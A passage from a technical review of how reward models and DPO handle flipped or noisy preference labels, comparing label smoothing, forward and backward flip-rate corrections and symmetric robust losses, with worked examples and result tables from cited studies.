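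This is the reverse of what fixed smoothing does, and it can cause the reverse error. In the three-pair example with clean labels, the method gives C a score of 2.65 and D a score of 3.81, which is the right order. But if D's true score were 3.5, below C's 4, D would get 2.81 and still rank above C. Flips make the flattening worse because the method counts them as uncertainty. At ε = 0.2, a preference that should be 99% ends up at 67%, compared with 73.5% under fixed smoothing at α = 0.1.

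The best α also depends on how many labels the model averages over. Averaging over many comparisons reduces the random variation that smoothing is meant to control, but not the bias that smoothing adds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend to larger batches.

In simulations with 50 or 1,000 training examples, the rule that uses the smaller of q and 1 − q gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. However, the rule used the true q, which is unknown in real training. The team then trained two language models, with 7 and 15 billion parameters, using an estimated q. GPT-4 and a separate reward model both more often rated their answers higher than those of models trained by DPO with a fixed α, and this held for several values of α. The experiments added no label errors, and both methods used the same training settings, so a different β might have produced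 the same gain.

### Training on known flips

An appendix to *B-Pref* directly tests whether label smoothing helps an agent recover from wrong labels. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, using 500 comparisons from the Mistake teacher, which reverses 10% of its answers. Smoothing with α = 0.05 improved the average true reward over five runs only marginally, and they concluded that it was not effective against corrupted labels. The evidence is limited to one task and one value of α, but because the test measured the simulator's true reward, better calibration alone could not count as success.

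Lee and colleagues took the numbers in their targets, 0.9 and 0.05, from Christiano and colleagues, who used a 5% flip rate to adjust the reward model's prediction rather than the labels. With that adjustment, if the labels for a pair agree 95% of the time, they count as evidence of a very clear preference. Smoothing would instead lower the pair's target from 95% to 90.5%.

### Accuracy on new kinds of comparison

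*GRAM* makes a much stronger case for smoothing. Its reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, then predicts the letter A or B. Wang, Gan and colleagues first trained it to write pairs of answers, without using any preference labels, and then fine-tuned it on up to 400,000 labelled comparisons with α = 0.1. They call smoothing critical to the result, but the measured gains are modest:

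| Reward model | Smoothing | Test data like the training data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 billion parameters | No | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Ordinary, 8 billion | Yes | 67.9% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary, 3 billion | No | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary, 3 billion | Yes | 66.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| GRAM, 3 billion | No | 68.4% | 82.1% | – |
| GRAM, 3 billion | Yes | 70.6% | 83.6% | – |

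The ordinary models in the table also predict A or B but skip the first training stage. RewardBench and HHH-Alignment are benchmarks made of comparisons that aren't in the training data. Since flattening alone can't change accuracy, smoothing must have changed how the models ranked some answers, mostly for the better.

Still, the experiments don't show that smoothing recovers preferences from wrong labels, because nobody flipped any labels or checked which ones were wrong. The gains could come from less overfitting to correct labels. Several gains are under one percentage point, and one score fell. The team also chose α = 0.1 after comparing results on the test sets, where larger values lowered accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Choosing it this way may overstate how well that setting works.

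Smoothing also helped when the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting language model's win rate in a comparison judged by GPT-4 rose from 6.75% to 8.82%. Smoothing may have improved how the reward model ordered answers, but it could also have helped by shrinking the margins. The reward is the probability that an answer beats a reference answer, and probabilities bunch together near 1. Two answers with margins of 4 and 6 get rewards of 0.982 and 0.998. Halving the margins gives 0.881 and 0.953, a gap more than four times as wide. The training system rescaled rewards to a standard range, but that can't undo a change in their relative spacing.

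### Confidence and accuracy in music comparisons

Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, measured both loss and accuracy, which makes it easier to separate calibration from order. They built reward models for generated music. An AI model labelled about 110,000 pairs of clips for pretraining, and people labelled a much smaller set for fine-tuning. The team smoothed only the AI's labels. (Their smoothing setting of 0.2 gives targets of 0.9 and 0.1, so α is 0.1.) Accuracy on 500 human comparisons was as follows:

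| Training | Musical quality | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| AI labels, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Smoothed AI labels, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the unsmoothed model was badly overconfident. Its loss on human comparisons could exceed 1.2, although it ordered about 71% of the pairs correctly. Its loss on the AI's own labels stayed steady. During training, smoothing made a large difference to the loss on human data but a much smaller one to accuracy, so its benefit before fine-tuning was mostly better calibration.

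The gain after fine-tuning comes from a change in how the model ranks responses. A plausible explanation is that smoothing made errors from the AI's labels easier for the human labels to correct. If the AI's labels have pushed a margin to the wrong side of zero, the human labels have to move it less from −2 than from −5, and fine-tuning lasted only about 250 steps.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Improvements of 2.6 and 3 percentage points amount to 13 and 15 pairs out of 500. The smoothed model also trained on the AI's labels for only 1.5 passes through the data, while the unsmoothed one trained until its loss levelled off at about 14,000 steps. Stopping early also prevents overfitting, so it may account for part of the gain. Ma and colleagues did find that, with smoothing, accuracy on these comparisons stayed within about one point of 75.3% from 2,000 to 20,000 steps. Smoothing may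 therefore be most useful when developers don't know when to stop training. On another set of human comparisons, though, accuracy began to fall after about 6,000 steps even with smoothing.

### Smoothing only the suspect labels

When developers smooth only the labels they distrust, they weaken those labels relative to the rest, which uniform smoothing can't do. At a margin of zero, for example, α = 0.2 cuts a suspect label's pull from 0.5 to 0.3 and leaves a trusted label's pull at 0.5.

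Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, took this approach with 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average gave the higher score to the reply labelled worse, even though they had trained on that label. In one such pair, someone asks how to study efficiently for a test. The reply labelled better is "That's a tough one", the other is a paragraph of sound advice, and the average margin is −5.86.

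To check these averages, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation data. It agreed with 95.6% of the recorded labels in the group of 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for human judges, but a difference this large suggests that many of the labels with the lowest margins are wrong.

Smoothing the 10% of labels with the lowest margins, at α = 0.05 or 0.2, made validation accuracy rise faster and then hold steady, whereas it later declined without smoothing. Reversing those labels also worked. Smoothing had almost no effect on pairs with little difference between the answers. The paper concludes that both methods work "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data".

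The team also ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the language model drifted away from its starting point quickly and erratically. The drift was steadier when the suspect labels in the reward model's training data had been smoothed or reversed. The result for smoothing is ambiguous, because smoothing also shrinks the rewards, which can slow drift by itself. But reversing the labels made the reward model's predictions more extreme and still steadied the drift, which suggests that better labels were the cause.

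*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from the same group, replaces each label with a soft target, σ(average margin). The paper calls this a form of label smoothing, but the target can fall below one half. For the question about studying, the target gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.3%, which in effect reverses the label.

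GPT-4 judged the resulting language models on 100 prompts per category. On harmful prompts, the soft-target version beat ordinary RLHF 69 times and lost 7 times, while simply reversing the least trusted labels gave 66 wins and 10 losses. The two methods scored 55.3 and 55.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions, compared with 50 for ordinary RLHF. On summaries of the kind in the training data, soft targets did better than label reversal, with 64 wins and 28 losses compared with 53 and 42. A third method, which corrected no labels and only added larger target margins for clear preferences, did just as well on summaries as soft targets, with 65 wins and 25 losses. The gains on harmful prompts therefore seem to come mainly from finding and reversing wrong labels, and those on summaries from information about how strong each preference is, neither of which uniform smoothing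 provides.

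## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Developers who know how often labels are flipped can build that rate into the loss in one of two ways, instead of smoothing the labels. With the right rate and enough data, both corrections recover the order of the outputs and the sizes of the gaps between them. However, the two corrections treat individual labels very differently, and using the wrong rate can be worse than making no correction.

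### From a transition matrix to one number

A transition matrix lists the chance that each true label turns into each recorded one. For a choice between a first and a second output it has four entries:

| True preference | Recorded as "first" | Recorded as "second" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 − ε₁ | ε₁ |
| Second | ε₂ | 1 − ε₂ |

In most classification problems the two error rates differ. A blood test may miss 10% of sick people and wrongly flag only 2% of healthy ones. In comparisons, "first" and "second" refer only to the order on the screen. Suppose annotators favour whichever output comes first, so the flip rate is ε₁ = 0.1 when the better output is first and ε₂ = 0.3 when it is second. If the order is random, each case occurs half the time, and the overall flip rate is 0.2 for every pair. If developers then discard the order, a single ε is enough to describe the errors, as long as the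 rate doesn't vary by pair or annotator.

### Forward correction

The forward correction leaves the labels alone and adjusts the reward model's prediction. The model's own σ(Δ) is the chance that an error-free label would favour the recorded winner. The chance that a label with flips does so is

(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

The corrected loss is the negative logarithm of this number. Training moves the adjusted prediction towards the recorded share, and moves σ(Δ) towards the share that error-free labels would have given.

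In the earlier example with outputs A, B, C and D, B beats A in 72.85% of the recorded labels when ε = 0.2. The adjusted prediction matches that share when σ(Δ) = (0.7285 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.881, which gives the true margin of 2. C beats B equally often, so C's score is 4. D beats A in 79.3% of the labels, which corrects to 98.9% and a score of 4.5. Annotators compared only these three pairs, and both ordinary training and smoothing rank C first. The correction recovers the true scores of 2, 4 and 4.5 for B, C and D.

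### Backward correction

The backward correction changes the loss so that the effects of flips cancel on average. Let m be the margin in the direction of the true preference. The recorded margin is m with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε. A corrected loss L should average out to the loss that the true label would have given, whichever output is better:

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε)L(−m) + εL(m) = ℓ(−m)

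Multiplying the first line by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates L(−m). The result is

L(Δ) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

Since ℓ(−Δ) equals ℓ(Δ) + Δ, this simplifies to

L(Δ) = ℓ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing gives the loss ℓ(Δ) + αΔ. The backward correction has the same form with a negative weight, α = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −1/3 at ε = 0.2. The two methods are both commonly used against label noise, but they push the margins in opposite directions.

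Suppose everyone agrees which output in a pair is better, and the reward model already gives that output a margin of 1. With clean labels, the average upward pull on the margin is 0.269. Flips at ε = 0.2 reduce it to 0.069. With the same flips, the backward correction restores the pull to 0.269, while smoothing with α = 0.2 produces a downward pull of 0.051.

The disagreement is odd, because people justify both remedies with the same model of random flips. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives smoothing as an upper bound on the forward loss. The forward loss is the negative logarithm of a weighted average of two probabilities. Smoothing with α = ε takes the weighted average of their negative logarithms, which is never smaller. The bound is exact at a margin of zero, but at a margin of 5 and ε = 0.2 the forward loss is 0.23 and the smoothed loss is 1.01. Smoothing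 approximates the forward loss worst on clear preferences, where flips distort the scores most.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object to the forward loss too, because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. This difference does little harm because, with enough data, the forward loss still reaches its minimum at the true preference probability, and the position of the minimum determines what the reward model learns.

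### How each method treats a single label

The two corrections agree on the best scores when labels are unlimited. On a single label they are far apart. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, derive the pull of the forward loss, in a version that gives each pair its own flip rate. It equals the ordinary pull σ(−Δ) multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)]

This factor is close to zero when the reward model strongly contradicts the label. At ε = 0.2, the pulls are:

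| Margin | Ordinary loss | Smoothing, α = 0.2 | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

The backward loss strengthens every label by the same amount, including the wrong ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that on a flipped label, their method moves the model in the wrong direction faster than ordinary training does. The method relies on right labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs.

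With the forward loss, a label at a margin of −5 produces about one fiftieth of the gradient it would under the standard loss. If the reward model is confident and right, a flipped label can hardly change it. But a correct label can hardly change a model that is confident and wrong, so an early mistake may persist.

### What the corrections cost

Flips compress the recorded shares for all large gaps into a narrow band below the maximum of 1 − ε. At ε = 0.2, the recorded share is 78.9% for a gap of 4, 79.6% for a gap of 5, and 80.0% for a gap of 10. A correction has to widen that band again, which also amplifies the chance variation.

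If annotators compare A and D 1,000 times, the expected share for D is 79.3%, but in about three such experiments out of ten, the observed share will be 80% or more by chance. The corrected margin then has no finite value. With 10,000 labels, this still happens about 5% of the time. Smaller gaps are less affected. For the gap of 2 between A and B, the standard error after 1,000 labels is 0.22 with flips and correction, compared with 0.10 for clean labels.

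For the backward loss, flips add variation to each comparison with a standard deviation of

√(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

times the size of the margin. That is 0.67 at ε = 0.2, 2.4 at 0.4 and 5.0 at 0.45. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the whole loss by 1 − 2ε leaves its minimum in the same place and keeps the variance bounded. But this also shrinks the useful part of the loss by the same factor, so the ratio of noise to signal still grows as ε nears one half.

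The backward loss also has no lower bound, because as a margin grows, ℓ(Δ) approaches zero while −εΔ/(1 − 2ε) falls without limit. If the labels on a pair conflict often enough, their opposing gradients cancel at a finite margin. A pair with a single label, the usual case for language models, has no opposing gradient. At ε = 0.2 the size of the gradient with respect to the margin never drops below 1/3, so a network that can memorise the label can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margin, whether the label is right or wrong.

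The forward loss can't run away like this. At ε = 0.2 it always lies between 0.22 and 1.61.

In practice, something outside the backward loss has to stop the margins from growing, such as early stopping or a penalty on large scores. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined a penalty on the square of the predicted rewards with a forward correction.

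### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied the backward correction to language models under the name robust DPO. They proved that, under certain conditions, the trained model's average true reward falls short of the best model's by at most an amount proportional to

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of trained parameters and n is the number of comparisons. Matching the guarantee for clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, the same factor as for simple majority votes, so flips still require more data even with the correction.

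The proof for robust DPO bounds the error in the model's parameters, and therefore in the reward gaps, whereas the guarantee Im and Li proved for uncorrected training concerns only the winner of each pair. However, the robust DPO proof assumes a known, uniform flip rate, a reference model whose answers cover all the relevant features, and a log-linear model, which for a language model amounts to training only the last layer. When the whole network trains, the bound contains a term that more data can't remove.

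For their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continue film reviews from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier stood in for the true reward, with positive reviews scoring higher. They dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, kept 10,000 for training and reversed each label with probability 0.4. They tested the corrected loss in DPO and also in a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning. The average true rewards after 1,000 training steps were:

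| Method | Clean labels | Flipped, ordinary loss | Flipped, smoothing | Flipped, backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

These gains are measured in true reward, so better calibration alone can't explain them. With DPO, the three methods ranked as the mathematics predicts, and smoothing did worse than the ordinary loss. Smoothing helped with a separate reward model, which its average pull on the margins doesn't explain.

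Part of the gain with DPO may come from faster training. At ε = 0.4, the correction adds 2 to a pull that otherwise never exceeds 1, so the model can move much further from its starting point in the same number of steps. Ordinary DPO with a smaller β or a longer run might have closed some of the gap. A longer run alone seems unlikely to be enough, since ordinary DPO's reward stayed at 0.88 from step 600 to step 1,000.

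The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, whose flip rate is unknown. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε, chose 0.1 because it gave robust DPO the best accuracy on part of the test set, and used the same value for smoothing. Another language model judged the trained models' answers against the dataset's preferred ones. For GPT-2 Large, the win rate was higher than the starting model's by 24.3% with robust DPO, 22.2% with DPO and 18.3% with smoothing. For Llama-2-7B, a larger model, the figures were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%.

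The order again fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker. Only robust DPO had its ε tuned, and a judge's preference for one set of answers doesn't show whether the model recovered any mislabelled pair.

### The 10% rule and its misreading

The forward correction is older than robust DPO. Christiano and colleagues used one with ε = 0.05 to allow for random answers. Ibarz and colleagues wrote out the formula, which replaces the prediction P̂ in the cross-entropy loss with 0.9P̂ + 0.05.

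In the appendix to B-Pref, Lee and colleagues cite both papers for their soft label, 0.9y + 0.05, where y is the recorded label. Applying these numbers to the label instead of the prediction turns the correction into label smoothing, which has the opposite effect.

B-Pref's Mistake teacher flips 10% of its labels. Given many labels, ordinary training would settle at a margin of 2.20. B-Pref's soft labels lower this to 1.82, and the formula that Christiano and colleagues used would raise it to 2.83. With the correct rate in that formula, ε = 0.1, the margin would have no upper limit, because the teacher's error-free answers always favour the better clip. B-Pref's disappointing result with this teacher is therefore evidence about smoothing and does not test the forward correction.

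Ibarz and colleagues tested simulated labelling mistakes on nine Atari games, using reward models with the forward correction. Their human annotators had made mistakes on 5 to 10% of comparisons. Error rates in that range had only a minor impact on most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration before any reward. The correction evidently doesn't make a reward model immune to labelling mistakes, but the experiment varied only the error rate, so we can't tell from it how much the correction helped.

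### Estimating the flip rate

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues didn't explain how they chose 10% as the share of random answers. Its alternative is to learn this share as another parameter, using cross-validation, which tests each fitted model on comparisons left out of its training.

The forward loss suits this purpose because its adjusted prediction is a probability for the recorded label, so losses at different values of ε are comparable. The backward loss doesn't allow this comparison, because a larger ε automatically lowers the loss when the average margin is positive.

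Pairs with obvious winners reveal the flip rate ε, because agreement on them levels off at 1 − ε. Without such pairs, different flip rates can explain the same data. For example, a recorded share of 73% fits a gap of 2 with ε = 0.2, a gap of 1.30 with ε = 0.1 and a gap of 0.99 with no flips.

Comparing outputs in a loop can also help estimate ε. If B beats A and C beats B 73% of the time each, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that C will beat A 87.8% of the time without flips and 78.9% with ε = 0.2. Comparing C with A therefore distinguishes the two explanations. The three pairs in the earlier example don't form a loop, so every ε from 0 to just under 20.7% fits the recorded shares perfectly. This method assumes the Bradley–Terry model holds, but real comparisons often depart from it.

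Estimates of the flip rate in real datasets vary widely. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues got their best results on the helpful and harmless data with ε = 0.1, while Im and Li cite work that puts the noise in that data above 25%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a program that flags suspicious labels and got 39% for the same data and 48% for SHP, another human preference dataset. If 48% were a uniform flip rate, matching clean labels would take about 500 times as much data.

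These figures probably don't all measure the same thing. A program that flags surprising labels can also flag close comparisons and honest disagreements, which a flip correction should leave alone.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

In the three-pair example, the true flip rate is 0.2, and unlimited labels give the following scores at different assumed rates:

| Assumed ε | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
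| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 1.87 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.56 | 3.12 | 2.43 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 2.13 | 4.26 | no finite value |

Assuming a flip rate of 15% instead of 20% undoes some of the flattening but leaves C above D. The order is correct only when the assumed rate exceeds about 19.4%, and D's score is finite only below 20.7%. Comparing C and D directly would be much easier than estimating the flip rate this precisely, since it restores the order even with no correction.

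Overestimating ε is usually worse than underestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 0.1, developers assume 0.2, and annotators favour one output in 89% of the recorded labels. The true gap is 4.4. But at ε = 0.2 no output should win more than 80% of its comparisons, and the corrected preference probability is (0.89 − 0.2)/0.6 = 115%. No margin can produce a probability above 100%, so both losses keep increasing the margin. As it grows, the gradient of the forward loss shrinks towards zero, while that of the backward loss never falls below 0.15 in magnitude. Both losses also keep increasing the margin for every other pair with a true gap above 1.95. Smaller gaps are overestimated, so a gap of 1 becomes 1.44.

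The opposite mistake, assuming a rate of 0.1 when the true rate is 0.2, caps the score gap for any single pair at 1.95. The scores are flatter than they should be but stay finite. A low guess is therefore safer when developers are unsure of the rate, especially with the backward loss. When flip rates vary between pairs, a correction based on the average is too strong for some pairs and too weak for others.

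### The argument that estimation is too fragile

Pan and colleagues doubt that transition matrices are a good basis for reward modelling. They argue that the matrices are hard to estimate, and that a fixed matrix misses errors that depend on content, such as those on complex or ambiguous prompts.

The forward correction helped only modestly in Pan and colleagues' experiments. They flipped labels in three datasets, trained small networks on top of a frozen reward model, and tested them on unmodified labels. On the HelpSteer dataset, the forward correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.080. A method designed for error rates that vary between examples reached 0.070, and Pan and colleagues' method, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar examples, reached 0.063. The forward correction also performed similarly to ordinary training on the other two datasets.

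On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, the forward correction reduced the average absolute error from 0.273 to 0.113, but the squared error only from 0.089 to 0.083. The correction may have moved flattened predictions back towards 0 and 1 without fixing many of those on the wrong side of 0.5.

These results only partly apply to comparisons. Pan and colleagues used ratings of single answers, which they split into good and bad. These labels lack the symmetry between first and second answer that comparisons have, so the correction needs two error rates instead of one, and estimating them is harder.

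*CleanRM* (2026), which also deals with labels on single answers, adds a small set of clean labels to calibrate the correction, because noisy feedback alone generally can't identify the error rates. The same idea looks practical for comparisons with a uniform flip rate. If experts recheck 400 pairs with obvious winners and the true rate is 20%, the estimate will usually fall between 16% and 24%.

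The estimate of ε depends heavily on which pairs developers recheck. At a true gap of 1, two error-free labels for the same pair disagree 39% of the time, because sincere choices between similar outputs vary. Developers who counted every such disagreement as a flip would greatly overestimate ε, which does more harm than underestimating it.

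## Loss functions that limit the pull of a single comparison

Correcting for flipped labels works well only when developers know the flip rate. A robust loss doesn't require an estimate of that rate, because it limits how much any one comparison can change the reward model. When flips are uniform, several robust losses still identify the right winner in each pair, but they lose information about how much better the winner is, and they are slow to correct a reward model that is confidently wrong.

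### Why uniform flips cancel out

The most widely studied robust losses are symmetric. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) defines a loss as symmetric if its values for all the possible labels always add up to the same constant. A comparison has two possible labels, so the condition is

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for every margin z

Cross-entropy fails this test, since the sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 5.01 at a margin of 5. The absolute error passes. It is the difference between 1 and the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label:

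ℓ(Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ)

The two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, so K is 1.

Let m be the margin in the direction of the error-free label. If flips reverse a share ε of the labels, the average loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m)

= (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m))

= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

The last term doesn't depend on the scores, and 1 − 2ε is positive for any flip rate below one half, so the scores that minimise the loss on noisy labels also minimise it on clean labels. This holds for the total loss over all pairs and for any network. Flips also multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. At ε = 0.4 the average gradient is a fifth of its size on clean labels, so training still needs more data.

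### What a symmetric loss gives up

Suppose a share η of the labels on a pair favours output a. The average absolute error is then η − (2η − 1)σ(Δ). For any η above one half, this keeps falling as the margin Δ grows, so the best margin is infinite whether 51% or 99% of people prefer a. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the same holds for language models, with a best prediction of 1 if more than half of error-free labels favour an answer and 0 otherwise. Absolute error therefore leads to the same prediction for a 60–40 split that reflects real disagreement as for unanimous agreement. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues keep some cross-entropy in their loss.

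In practice, training stops long before any margin becomes infinite. Margins on clear preferences grow faster, so some information about the gaps remains, and the amount depends on when training stops.

In the earlier example, annotators compare only A with B, B with C, and A with D. Under the absolute error, all three margins grow without end, so the loss can't determine whether C or D ranks higher, even with clean labels. That is the only reason flips do no further damage. If annotators compare all six pairs, unlimited data give the right order.

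A compromise is to cut cross-entropy short. With p = σ(Δ), the cross-entropy loss equals an infinite series:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

The first term of the Taylor series for cross-entropy is the absolute error. Truncated cross-entropy keeps the first few terms. With four terms, the loss cannot exceed about 2.08, but unlike the absolute error it is not symmetric, so flipped labels move its minimum.

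In return, the four-term loss keeps some information about the gaps. If 60% of the recorded labels favour an output, the prediction settles at 64%, and if 73% do, it settles at 85%. If the share is above 80%, the margin grows without limit. A forward correction with ε = 0.2 has the same threshold. In general, t terms correspond to a flip rate of 1/(t + 1), so choosing the number of terms means roughly guessing the flip rate.

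In the three-pair example with 20% flips, the four-term loss scores B, C and D at 1.71, 3.41 and 4.11, which is the right order. With 30% flips, the scores are 0.93, 1.86 and 1.31, and C wrongly ranks above D again.

### Which labels lose their pull

The slope of each loss determines how strongly a label moves the scores. The following slopes are for α = ε = 0.1, and a negative slope means that training raises the margin:

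| Loss | Margin of −4 (the model strongly disputes the label) | Margin of +4 (the model agrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.98 | −0.02 |
| Label smoothing | −0.88 | +0.08 |
| Forward correction | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Backward correction | −1.11 | −0.14 |
| Truncated cross-entropy, four terms | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Absolute error | −0.02 | −0.02 |

With the last two losses and the forward correction, a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction has little effect on training. The absolute error reduces the effect most, because a label at a margin of −4 has no more pull than one at +4. Its pull is greatest at a margin of zero, so training concentrates on pairs where the model rates both options about equally. Under smoothing and the backward correction, a conflicting label keeps nearly all its pull or gains more.

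The weak pull of a robust loss, like that of the forward correction, guards against wrong labels but also slows the correction of the model's own mistakes. Suppose every label on a pair is correct but the margin starts at −4. With the same small step size, the absolute error needs about 13 times as many steps as cross-entropy to bring the margin up to zero. From −8, it needs about 330 times as many.

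DPO starts with every margin at zero, but the model can still become confidently wrong during training. If most comparisons favour longer answers, it may learn to score a long, wrong answer well above a short, correct one. At a margin of −4, correct labels on these exceptions have about 1/55 of the pull under a robust loss that they would have under cross-entropy. A robust loss can therefore entrench a pattern that holds for most of the data at the expense of the pairs where it fails.

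### The case for symmetric losses on preferences

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the cancellation argument to prove a guarantee about language models. They assume that the truly better output wins more than half of the error-free comparisons, that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, that outputs differ in quality, and that the reference model can produce all of them. They also assume that flip rates are below one half and don't depend on the content of the pair.

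Under these conditions, a reward model that minimises any of the common symmetric losses on unlimited noisy data ranks all outputs correctly. A language model optimised for the learned reward, with the usual KL penalty, then achieves a higher average true reward than the reference model. The same holds when DPO's implicit reward replaces the separate reward model.

The second half of this guarantee is weak. If the four outputs in the example are equally likely under the reference model, its average true reward is 2.625. Any correctly ordered scores satisfy the theorem, so the trained model could average 2.63 or nearly 4.5. Nishimori and colleagues state that symmetric losses don't recover the sizes of the rewards.

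The rule about content also excludes one of the paper's motivating examples, an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's. The theorem allows flip rates to depend on which output comes first, and these amount to a single rate when the order is random. But swapping the positions of two answers doesn't remove a bias towards one of the models.

Their first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit having the higher reward. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley–Terry model, flipped some of them and measured how often the trained network scored the larger digit higher:

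| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Absolute error | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |

The ramp loss has a constant slope for margins Δ between −1 and 1 and zero slope outside that range. The unhinged loss is 1 − Δ, so every label has the same pull whatever its margin.

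Flattening the scores can't change accuracy, so the absolute error and the ramp loss did help the network recover the right order. The theorem doesn't fully explain why, because it also applies to the unhinged loss, which did worse than cross-entropy at 10% flips. Accuracy under cross-entropy probably fell because the network memorised wrong labels over its 100 passes through the data, and the two better losses probably limited this by giving less weight to labels that contradicted its predictions. The bias that flips cause with unlimited data is unlikely to explain the fall, because the pairs covered all the digits, and with even coverage flips only flatten the scores. Stopping training earlier might have helped cross-entropy too.

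The gains were smaller for language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers against reference answers. Flipping 40% of the comparisons lowered the win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% for DPO and from 63.3% to 60.7% for the absolute error. On the helpful and harmless data, it fell from 84.5% to 79.6% for DPO and from 85.8% to 82.1% for the absolute error.

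On UltraFeedback, the absolute error led by 5.2 points with 40% flips added, but it already led by 3.0 points with none added. That initial lead could reflect errors in the original labels, but it could also reflect the different strength of the two losses at the one value of β tested. The ten repetitions varied only the sampling of answers, so the reported spreads don't include differences between training runs.

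Robust DPO, which uses the backward correction, did no better than DPO here, even with the true flip rate. However, the formula printed for it adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it, which would turn the method into a form of smoothing. If the code had the same error, the experiment did not test the backward correction.

### Side by side on control tasks

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, compared several defences under the same conditions. They trained PEBBLE with a scripted teacher that reversed 30% of its answers, then added one defence at a time. The walking tasks measure total true reward and the other two measure the percentage of successful attempts. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs:

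| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22.0 ± 13.8 | 8.6 ± 4.8 |
| Label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 27.8 ± 21.0 | 4.2 ± 2.3 |
| Absolute error | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71.2 ± 31.0 | 17.8 ± 26.9 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36.0 ± 35.2 | 20.2 ± 31.4 |
| Dropping high-loss pairs | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74.1 ± 20.9 | 37.6 ± 26.1 |

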